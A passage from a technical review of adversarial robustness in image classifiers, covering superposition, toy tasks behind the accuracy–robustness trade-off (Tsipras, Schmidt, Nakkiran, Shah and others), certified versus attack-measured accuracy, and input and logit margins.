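Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the fragility is not a general effect of reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did fall as the bottleneck narrowed, from 77.2% to 50.2%. But they are also evidence against overlap between class directions as the main cause of errors in these networks. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but a bottleneck at the end of the network doesn't control it.

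Superposition can also arise without a bottleneck. Increasing the penalty on large weights in a CIFAR-10 transformer reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its final representation from 29 to 6, and raised the correlation with the predicted pattern from 0.14 to 0.79. This result again describes the form of the attacks, not how much they must change an input to succeed.

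Earlier layers are harder to study because nobody has a list of their features. Researchers estimate one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet and found smaller reconstruction errors on adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, images altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as unaltered images. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in these networks.

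Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and reached a conflicting result. They calculate each dictionary feature's share p of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value in toy models.

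In one study, adversarial training made networks more robust and raised their effective number of features when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number of features fell. This pattern held across fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A network can therefore become more robust without a drop in superposition, at least by this measure.

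### Fragile classifiers without superposition

Even in the toy task, the experiments show only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, as Stevinson and colleagues say themselves. A counterexample to its being necessary needs no hidden layer at all. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a large number d of weak inputs. Each weak input is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, so it says almost nothing about the class alone. (The task also has one stronger input, which the classifier here ignores.)

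With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak inputs has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.06 towards the other class reverses the sign of the mean, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. No features share a dimension here, because the classifier reads each input directly.

The attack also transfers because, as Tsipras and colleagues point out, any classifier that relies on the same weak inputs fails under the same shift. Transfer between image models is therefore not specific evidence for superposition, although superposition can produce it.

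*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general account, in which fragility comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's budget counts a change of a given size equally in every input direction. A classifier that has learned the data well gives more weight to directions in which each class varies little, because a small difference there is strong evidence of which class an input belongs to.

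They study two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data varies in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose the class means are ±2 in one input, with a standard deviation of 2, and ±0.3 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier's weights are 0.5 and 30, so it relies almost entirely on the input with the smaller spread.

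This classifier is right 99.9% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.33 from each class mean in the 2-norm. A boundary perpendicular to the line between the means would be 2.02 away. A move of 0.3 has the same 2-norm in either input, but it covers three standard deviations of the low-spread input and only 0.15 standard deviations of the other. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker penalised for 2-norm distance can add the least loss when the data varies equally in every direction. They also showed that adversarial training moves the learned covariance towards that equal spread, which makes the classifier depend less on low-spread inputs.

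"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10. Each training image was altered slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. The small changes must therefore have carried information that helps classify unaltered images.

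Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain this too, if attacks activate overlapping combinations of useful features, but they did not test the idea. The toy tasks separate the two explanations more clearly. In the argmax task, a network with enough hidden neurons can follow the true rule and reach the attainable margin at every point, so any smaller margin is due to the network, not the task. In the Gaussian task, even the most accurate classifier possible is fragile, however many hidden neurons the network has.

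## Testing whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered inputs. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), it raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The data may make this tradeoff unavoidable for every classifier, or the tradeoff may come from too little training data, models that are too simple, or training that learns the wrong features. Researchers have built toy tasks for all of these explanations, and each task includes the premise that makes its explanation true.

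### A conflict built into the data

The weak inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' task gave an example of fragility without superposition. The task also has one strong input, which equals the label y (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and −y otherwise.

In that example, averaging 10,000 weak inputs with means of ±0.03 gave 99.9% accuracy, and shifting each input by 0.06 reduced it to 0.1%. With d weak inputs and means of ±3/√d, both accuracies stay the same and the required shift is 6/√d, which shrinks as d grows. A shift smaller than 1 can't change the sign of the strong input, so a classifier that uses only that input keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack.

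Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy, at most 76%.

The proof relies on the 5% of points whose strong input is wrong. After the attack, a typical point of class +1 looks exactly like a misleading point from class −1. A classifier with 99% accuracy must label at least four-fifths of the misleading points correctly, so it gives the wrong label to at least four-fifths of the typical points under attack.

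More data or a larger network can't remove this conflict. But it would disappear if the strong input always matched the label, or if ε were too small to make one class's weak inputs look like the other's.

On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Ordinary training on the strongly correlated pixels alone produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker ones raised accuracy but lowered robustness. This shows that linear classifiers use weakly correlated features, but it doesn't show that every accurate classifier must.

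*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that attacks needed smaller changes to fool the more accurate ones. By the paper's fitted formula, the required change, measured in the ∞-norm, shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. This evidence has a similar limitation because it is a correlation among existing networks, which also differ in design.

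### Too little data

In the next task, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but learning it takes more data than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, generate each input as yθ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The vector θ is unknown and has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single training point is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. To reach 99% robust accuracy in the ∞-norm, the number of points must grow roughly as ε²√d.

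Suppose x and θ each have 10,000 entries, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 6. A linear classifier uses the average of yx over the training points as its weights. With one training point, it labels about 99.7% of new points correctly, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 is about 0.5%. With ten training points, its robust accuracy rises to about 99%.

With a single training point, most of each weight is noise. The noise in different weights largely cancels out on an ordinary new point, but an attacker can make it add up, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

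A better learning method can't close the gap. When θ is random and there are few training points, the best estimate of θ has entries so small that an attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive point and add it to every negative one. The training data then give no information about which class an altered point came from, so every method does about as badly as guessing.

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These results are consistent with a shortage of training data, but they don't show how high robust accuracy would rise with more.

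The additional images may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into one part that measures accuracy and another that measures whether predictions stay the same under attack. Reducing the second part requires no labels, and adding unlabelled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where a larger training set lowers a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

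A recent theorem seems to contradict the sample-size gap. The theorem uses the VC dimension to measure the complexity of a set of classifiers. This is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. On the hardest data distribution for the set, ordinary learning needs a number of training points proportional to the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that the same is true of robust learning, whatever changes the attacker may make.

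Both results can hold because the Gaussian task is much easier than the worst case. Linear classifiers on 10,000 inputs have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the general guarantee requires a number of points proportional to that. In the example above, one point was enough for accuracy and ten for robustness.

The theorem also requires a different learning method. An idealised form of adversarial training, which chooses the single classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set, can fail even when one of the available classifiers is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train a separate classifier on each subset of the data and take a majority vote. With 20 training points, this requires more than a million classifiers, so the exact method is impractical. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also combines classifiers trained on different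 samples.

### Too simple a classifier

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks where accuracy and robustness conflict only among simple classifiers. In the first task, every input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 22,500 inputs, their sum has a mean of 450 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 150, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250, which is far more than needed to reverse its sign.

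Rounding every input to the nearest of +1 and −1 before adding them up undoes the attack, so robust accuracy is also 99.9%. A linear classifier can't round, and if it uses only one input, the attack can't change its prediction, but it is right only 51% of the time. Using more inputs makes it more accurate and less robust.

Rounding is a simple fix, so Nakkiran designed a second task in which it doesn't work. The label is a function g of a string of random bits, and g is so hard to compute that any practical program does barely better than guessing. Another input gives the label directly, but its value is so small that the attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier can be perfectly accurate by reading that input, while a robust one has to compute g. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature. The task shows that robustness can require an exponentially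 more complex classifier, but it doesn't show that this happens with photographs.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the rounding idea on real images. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference. The rounding idea assumes that pixel values are close to black or white, which is true of most MNIST pixels but not of the colour values in CIFAR-10.

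*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, where a classifier's boundary can have any shape. It compares the boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the classifier with the lowest robust error at ε. The two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners.

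This supports Nakkiran's view that the conflict can come from restricting the classifier, at least for small ε. However, the theorem limits how far the boundary moves but does not limit how many points change their label. It also assumes continuous probability densities, so it does not cover the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong input has only two values. For finite data, the guarantee requires more than ε^(−1.5d) training points in d dimensions. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that is over 10¹⁵ points.

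Two recent experiments varied model capacity directly. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) used synthetic data and models that learn from examples in their input. The number of extra examples needed to keep the same error under attack grew with the square of the attack radius, as in the Gaussian task. Increasing capacity 16-fold reduced the coefficient of this growth by about 44%, from 1,195 to 675, so the larger model still needed more than half as many extra examples as the smaller one.

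*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the other experiment, which used real images and adjusted the complexity of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. More complex versions generally resisted gradient-based attacks better. Reducing complexity could instead improve robustness against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores. Gradient masking could produce this pattern, so the gains against gradient-based attacks don't establish that the input margins grew.

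### Are the classes in real images far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues argued that image datasets don't have the overlap that Tsipras and colleagues built into their task. They measured the ∞-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The half-separation bound implies that some classifier is robust at ε on all of these images if ε is less than half the smallest distance.

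| Dataset | Usual ε | Half the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.090 |

Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. Yang and colleagues left out a few SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images, including identical photographs labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. If they had kept these images, the smallest distance would have been zero.

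They also showed that the nearest-class rule, which is robust up to half the separation between classes, doesn't need abrupt changes in its output. Suppose each class's score is its distance from the input divided by half the separation. At a data point, the correct class scores 0 and the others score at least 2, and moving the input by up to half the separation changes each score by at most 1.

The measured distances between classes are weaker evidence against a conflict than they appear, because random points in high dimensions are far apart even when their classes overlap. Suppose we draw 50,000 points, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, from Tsipras and colleagues' task with 10,000 weak inputs. The closest two points of different classes will typically be about 4.4 apart in the ∞-norm. Half of that is more than 35 times the attack size of 0.06, yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate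 and robust on new points from this task. For photographs, Yang and colleagues expect very similar images of different classes to be rare.

The same caution applies to their demonstration that networks can represent robust classifiers. They trained networks with access to the test images, and robust accuracy reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, so a standard network has enough capacity to be robust on nearly every image in these datasets. But a sufficiently flexible network could also be robust on a finite sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, and would still fail on new points.

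Their experiments with ordinary training sets are more informative about current methods. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. TRADES training penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on an attacked copy, and dropout switches off random neurons during training.

| Training | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images |
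|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **93.81%** | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | **93.45%** | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.69% | 78.81% | **52.32%** |

Yang and colleagues concluded that poor generalisation is a major obstacle, since the networks learned to be robust on the training images but not on new ones. Dropout narrowed this gap mainly by lowering robust accuracy on the training images, although it also raised robust test accuracy by 3.7 points. With adversarial training, though, dropout left robust test accuracy almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run, and true robust accuracy may be lower because the attack used only 10 steps of PGD.

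### Features that training ignores

Training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with inputs that each predict the label perfectly but require boundaries of different complexity. The simple input lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. Along each of the other 49 inputs, the classes alternate across five intervals, called slabs, so separating them takes four thresholds.

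Shuffling some of the inputs between examples showed which ones a trained network used. Shuffling all 49 slab inputs had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the simple input reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could learn the slabs, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple input was missing.

Ignoring the slabs costs margin. Suppose the gaps between slabs are 0.2 wide, like the gap in the simple input. Two points of different classes then differ by at least 0.2 in each of the 50 inputs, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart in the 2-norm, and the attainable margin is 0.71. A boundary that uses only the simple input has a margin of 0.1, a seventh of that. In the ∞-norm there would be no loss, because the separation is only 0.2 and the attainable margin is also 0.1. (Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random, which changes distances in the ∞-norm but not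 in the 2-norm.)

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple input, one three-slab input and many noise inputs. Gradient descent gives the simple input a far larger weight than the slab input, even when the simple input separates the classes by a much narrower gap. In their experiments, adversarial training increased the margin somewhat, but the networks still ignored the complex inputs.

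For a test closer to real data, Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a 1 above a truck for the other. Four large image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. When the researchers computed a single perturbation to fool one network on many images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

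These images have an obvious simple feature because the researchers added it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work relied on such semi-synthetic data because features in natural images are hard to define. They give a formal definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

The amount of training data may also affect which features a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a network will switch from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the improvement in its predictions outweighs the added complexity. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the predicted order as the training set grew. By this account, more data would not lead a network to use the slabs in the slab task, because the simple input already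 predicts every label.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can even reduce the robust accuracy it is meant to improve. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for a linear classifier with fewer training points than input features. In their main example, one feature is always +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the rest are Gaussian noise. The attacker may change only the useful feature, by less than 6, so a classifier that uses only that feature is perfectly accurate and robust.

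With noise of standard deviation 1, the robust error of the widest-margin classifier is approximately

Φ(−(6 − ε_test)(6 − ε_train) / √(d/n))

Here d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training points, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For d = 1,000, n = 50 and ε_test = 4, the robust error is about 0.4% with ordinary training (ε_train = 0) and about 19% with adversarial training at ε_train = 4.

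During adversarial training, the attack moves the useful input from ±6 to ±2, so that input separates the training points less clearly. Because there are so few points, the noise inputs also happen to separate them, and the classifier gives the noise more weight relative to the useful input. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack but makes many more errors on unattacked inputs.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect with images. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the error under attacks that black out a 2 × 2 patch, but on larger subsets it reduced the error. They tested every possible patch position, so a weak attack can't explain the result. For photographs of birds under changes in lighting, adversarial training hurt with fewer than 200 training images and helped with more.

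The effect depends on the attack removing information about the class. The theorem covers changes to the useful input and changes that are small in the 1-norm, but not the ∞-norm changes used in most robustness benchmarks.

### Which premises hold for real images

| Toy task | Built-in premise | Evidence from real images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong input and many weak ones | The strong input is sometimes wrong, and the attack can reverse the weak ones | Linear MNIST classifiers use weak pixels, but nobody has shown that accurate classifiers must |
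| Gaussian classes | A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes more data | Consistent with results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN |
| Inputs of +1 and −1 | A linear classifier is too simple to be robust | Thresholding helps on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 |
| One simple input and many slabs | A simple feature is enough to predict the label | Confirmed only in images built to have such a feature |
| One useful input and many noise inputs | The attack targets the useful input, and data are scarce | Confirmed for small training sets with masks, blur and lighting changes |

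On CIFAR-10, networks can be robust on nearly all their training images but fewer than half of the test images, which most clearly suggests a failure to generalise. But the same pattern would appear in a small sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep adding training data. Robust accuracy will approach ordinary accuracy if data are the only limit, but if the conflict is unavoidable, a gap will remain however large the training set becomes.

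## Checking a small-model finding in larger networks

A toy task provides exact margins, true labels and the attainable margin. These are not available for a large network trained on photographs, so a test at that scale needs a prediction that doesn't depend on them.

### What is lost with size

Exact radii are the first measurement to become impractical as networks grow. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* puts the practical limit of exact methods at about 100,000 neurons, but these methods can also fail on much smaller networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran α,β-CROWN on adversarially trained convolutional networks with seven layers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the verifier proved none of the first 10 images robust, even for an MNIST network that resisted attack on 98.97% of test images at ε = 0.1.

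The true labels inside the ball are also unknown. The attainable margin is unknown too, because the separations Yang and colleagues measured apply only to sampled images.

### Current results on image benchmarks

The table gives the highest robust accuracies under attack and the highest certified accuracies in recent comparisons. The attack results come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, and from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed 186 of the leaderboard's models. The certified results come from Melis and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

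| Dataset | Norm and ε | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ∞-norm, 0.1 | – | 98.53% |
| MNIST | ∞-norm, 0.3 | – | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ∞-norm, 2/255 | – | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ∞-norm, 8/255 | 75.28% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.5 | 87.28% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ∞-norm, 8/255 | 42.66% | – |
| TinyImageNet | ∞-norm, 1/255 | – | 28.19% |
| ImageNet | ∞-norm, 4/255 | 62.12% | – |

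The two figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from different networks, so the 35-point gap between them does not measure the uncertainty in either network's robust accuracy. The certified figure comes from SortNet, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz limit. The best ReLU network in the comparison has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under attack of 36.69%, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. But it classifies only 53.69% of unaltered images correctly.

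Melis and colleagues trained that network to match the output probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher and to minimise a loss based on interval bounds. The teacher is more accurate, at 73.55% on unaltered images and 41.99% under attack, but the verifier could prove nothing about it. An experimenter therefore often has to choose between a network whose robust accuracy is known to within a narrow range and a more accurate one whose robust accuracy has only an upper bound.

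Accuracy measured under one attack may also fall under another. One CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, which includes an added component called MeanSparse, scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under an attack that replaces misleading gradients with approximate ones. The network with the highest CIFAR-10 score also uses MeanSparse, so its score of 75.28% may be too high as well. If a toy task predicts a difference of only two or three percentage points between large networks, an attack can't reliably confirm it.

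Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of identical architecture and found that those robust in the ∞-norm were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Stating the prediction first

A prediction from a small model can carry over to a larger network only if it concerns something measurable in both, such as the ratio between margins in two sets of directions, the order in which inputs become vulnerable, or the effect of a change to the training data. The experimenter should also write down in advance which result would count against the finding. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad result, for example by blaming an unexpectedly large margin on a weak attack.

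A finding can pass one test and fail another. In image classifiers, including vision transformers, the superposition account predicted the form of the attacks but not how often they succeeded.

### Margins in chosen directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested whether networks have small margins only in directions that help separate the classes. They measured the margin in a subspace, which is the length of the shortest change within that subspace that flips the network's predicted label.

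The first experiment used a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. One direction separates the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contain only noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation keeps the useful direction from lining up with any single input coordinate. A network with 10 hidden layers of 500 neurons labelled all the test points correctly. For comparison, an appendix gives the same measurements for a linear classifier. The table shows median margins in the 2-norm.

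| Directions available to the search | Network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The class direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| 3 random noise directions | 102 | 193 |
| 3 random directions from the whole space | 27.9 | 12.1 |

(The published formula puts the classes at −5 and +5 along the class direction, but a margin of 2.5 fits classes at −2.5 and +2.5.)

The network's margin is about 40 times larger in three noise directions than in the class direction. The contrast is much smaller for three random directions from the whole space, because each is partly aligned with the class direction. Choosing directions without regard to the data could therefore miss most of the effect.

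An ideal classifier would ignore the noise completely, so its margin in those directions would be infinite. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show why a finite training set prevents this, using a linear classifier after one gradient step from zero. With N training points, its weight in the class direction is a sum of N equal terms. Each noise weight is a sum of N random terms, which mostly cancel, so it grows only in proportion to √N. If the classes lie at −c and +c and the noise has standard deviation σ, the margin in S noise directions is larger than the margin in the class direction by a factor of about

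(c/σ) √(N/S)

For c = 2.5 and all 99 noise directions, the factor is about 25, and quadrupling the data would double it. The measured factor is 15 for the fully trained linear classifier and only 5 for the network, so the network's output still depends substantially on the noise. The margins come from DeepFool, which can overestimate them, so the true margins in the noise directions may be even smaller.

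The useful directions for photographs aren't known in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies.

This pattern could have come from the architecture instead of the data. The researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. If the data determined the margins, the large margins should move from the high frequencies to the low ones. The pattern reversed on MNIST and ImageNet, though not exactly. CIFAR-10 gave a weaker test because its margins were nearly even across frequencies before the swap.

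For CIFAR-10 they removed the high frequencies from the training images instead. The resulting network had much larger margins at those frequencies and still labelled 89.67% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.03% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network labelled only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it had been relying on the high frequencies.

In a second synthetic dataset, the two classes alternate across 12 positions spaced 10 apart in one direction. In another direction, they lie at −c and +c, so a single threshold separates them. When c was below 0.2, the network used the alternating positions and barely depended on the second direction. Once c rose above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the single threshold. That boundary has a margin of at most c, whereas the alternating positions allow a margin of at least 5. Moving the training points slightly in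 the second direction therefore changed the boundary in the first.

In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attacks changed the training images almost entirely at low frequencies, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism. The evidence is weaker than in the frequency swap, because the toy result doesn't predict how much the margins should grow or establish what outcome would rule the mechanism out.

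### When logit margins rank inputs correctly

The logit margin is easier to compute than the input margin, but it can substitute for the input margin only in a margin-consistent network, where both margins rank the inputs in the same order. The rankings can differ when the slope of the score varies between inputs. If the score has slope 1 near one input and slope 4 near another, logit margins of 1 and 2 correspond to input margins of 1 and 0.5, so the order is reversed.

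*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) measures consistency with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two margins rank 87.5% of pairs in the same order. All the networks were robustly trained.

| Networks | Norm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 of 19 networks | ∞-norm | 0.68 to 0.82 |
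| CIFAR-10, the other two | ∞-norm | **0.28 and 0.43** |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | ∞-norm | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | 2-norm | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | ∞-norm | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The two exceptions both came from methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly, one of them the MMA training of Ding and colleagues. Two networks are too few to show that such training is the cause, and a 2-norm network from the same group reached 0.66. High robust accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either, since the network with a correlation of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest on the list.

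The logit margin identifies vulnerable images better in consistent networks. In the 17 consistent networks, a threshold on the logit margin that catches 95% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images (those with an error within 8/255) also flags 13% to 33% of the robust ones. In the two exceptions, it flags about 83% of the robust images, which makes it nearly useless.

The threshold also differs between networks, from 1.2 to 11.0 among the consistent CIFAR-10 networks, so an experimenter has to set it separately for each. To test a toy prediction about which inputs are vulnerable, an experimenter can attack a few hundred images to check consistency, then rank the rest by logit margin. The correlations rely on input margins estimated by attack, so this check can't expose errors that the attack misses.

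### Do larger margins predict better accuracy?

In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) asked whether networks with larger input margins are more accurate on new data. He first varied only the width of small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Average margin and test accuracy both rose with width.

He also trained networks on data with deliberate errors. He first mislabelled 20% of the MNIST training images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones, which made the margins of the correctly labelled images much smaller at every width. In another version, he replaced the same shares of images with random noise but kept their labels. This had much less effect on the margins of the remaining images, and almost none in the widest networks.

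The half-separation bound suggests that wrong labels reduce margins by putting very similar images in different classes, which forces the boundary to pass between them. On MNIST, wrong labels did sharply reduce many images' distances to the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10, most of these distances barely changed, but the margins still fell. In the widest networks trained on wrong labels, this distance explained only 17% of the variation in margins on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10. The margins were also about ten times smaller than the distances, so the distance between images is a poor predictor of the margin that training reaches.

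The link between margin and accuracy also weakened when settings other than width changed, so an experiment that varied only the width would overstate how general the link is. Mouton tested it on a public benchmark with eight groups of convolutional networks, which differ in settings such as depth, batch size and weight penalty. The rank correlation between average input margin and test accuracy averaged only 0.24 and ranged from −0.14 to 0.68 across groups. A more accurate search for the boundary didn't strengthen the correlation.

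Mouton improved the predictions by restricting the search to the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, known as the top principal components. This raised the average correlation to 0.66. The margins still predicted poorly in some cases. Two of the groups differed mainly in that one used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. The correlation was 0.66 for the group with it and 0.22 for the group without.

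The method assumes that the directions with the most variation are the ones that separate the classes. Mouton gives a toy example where this is false. The classes lie at −1 and +1 in one input, and every other input is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The top principal components are then almost pure noise, so the restricted margin is far larger than the true margin of 1.
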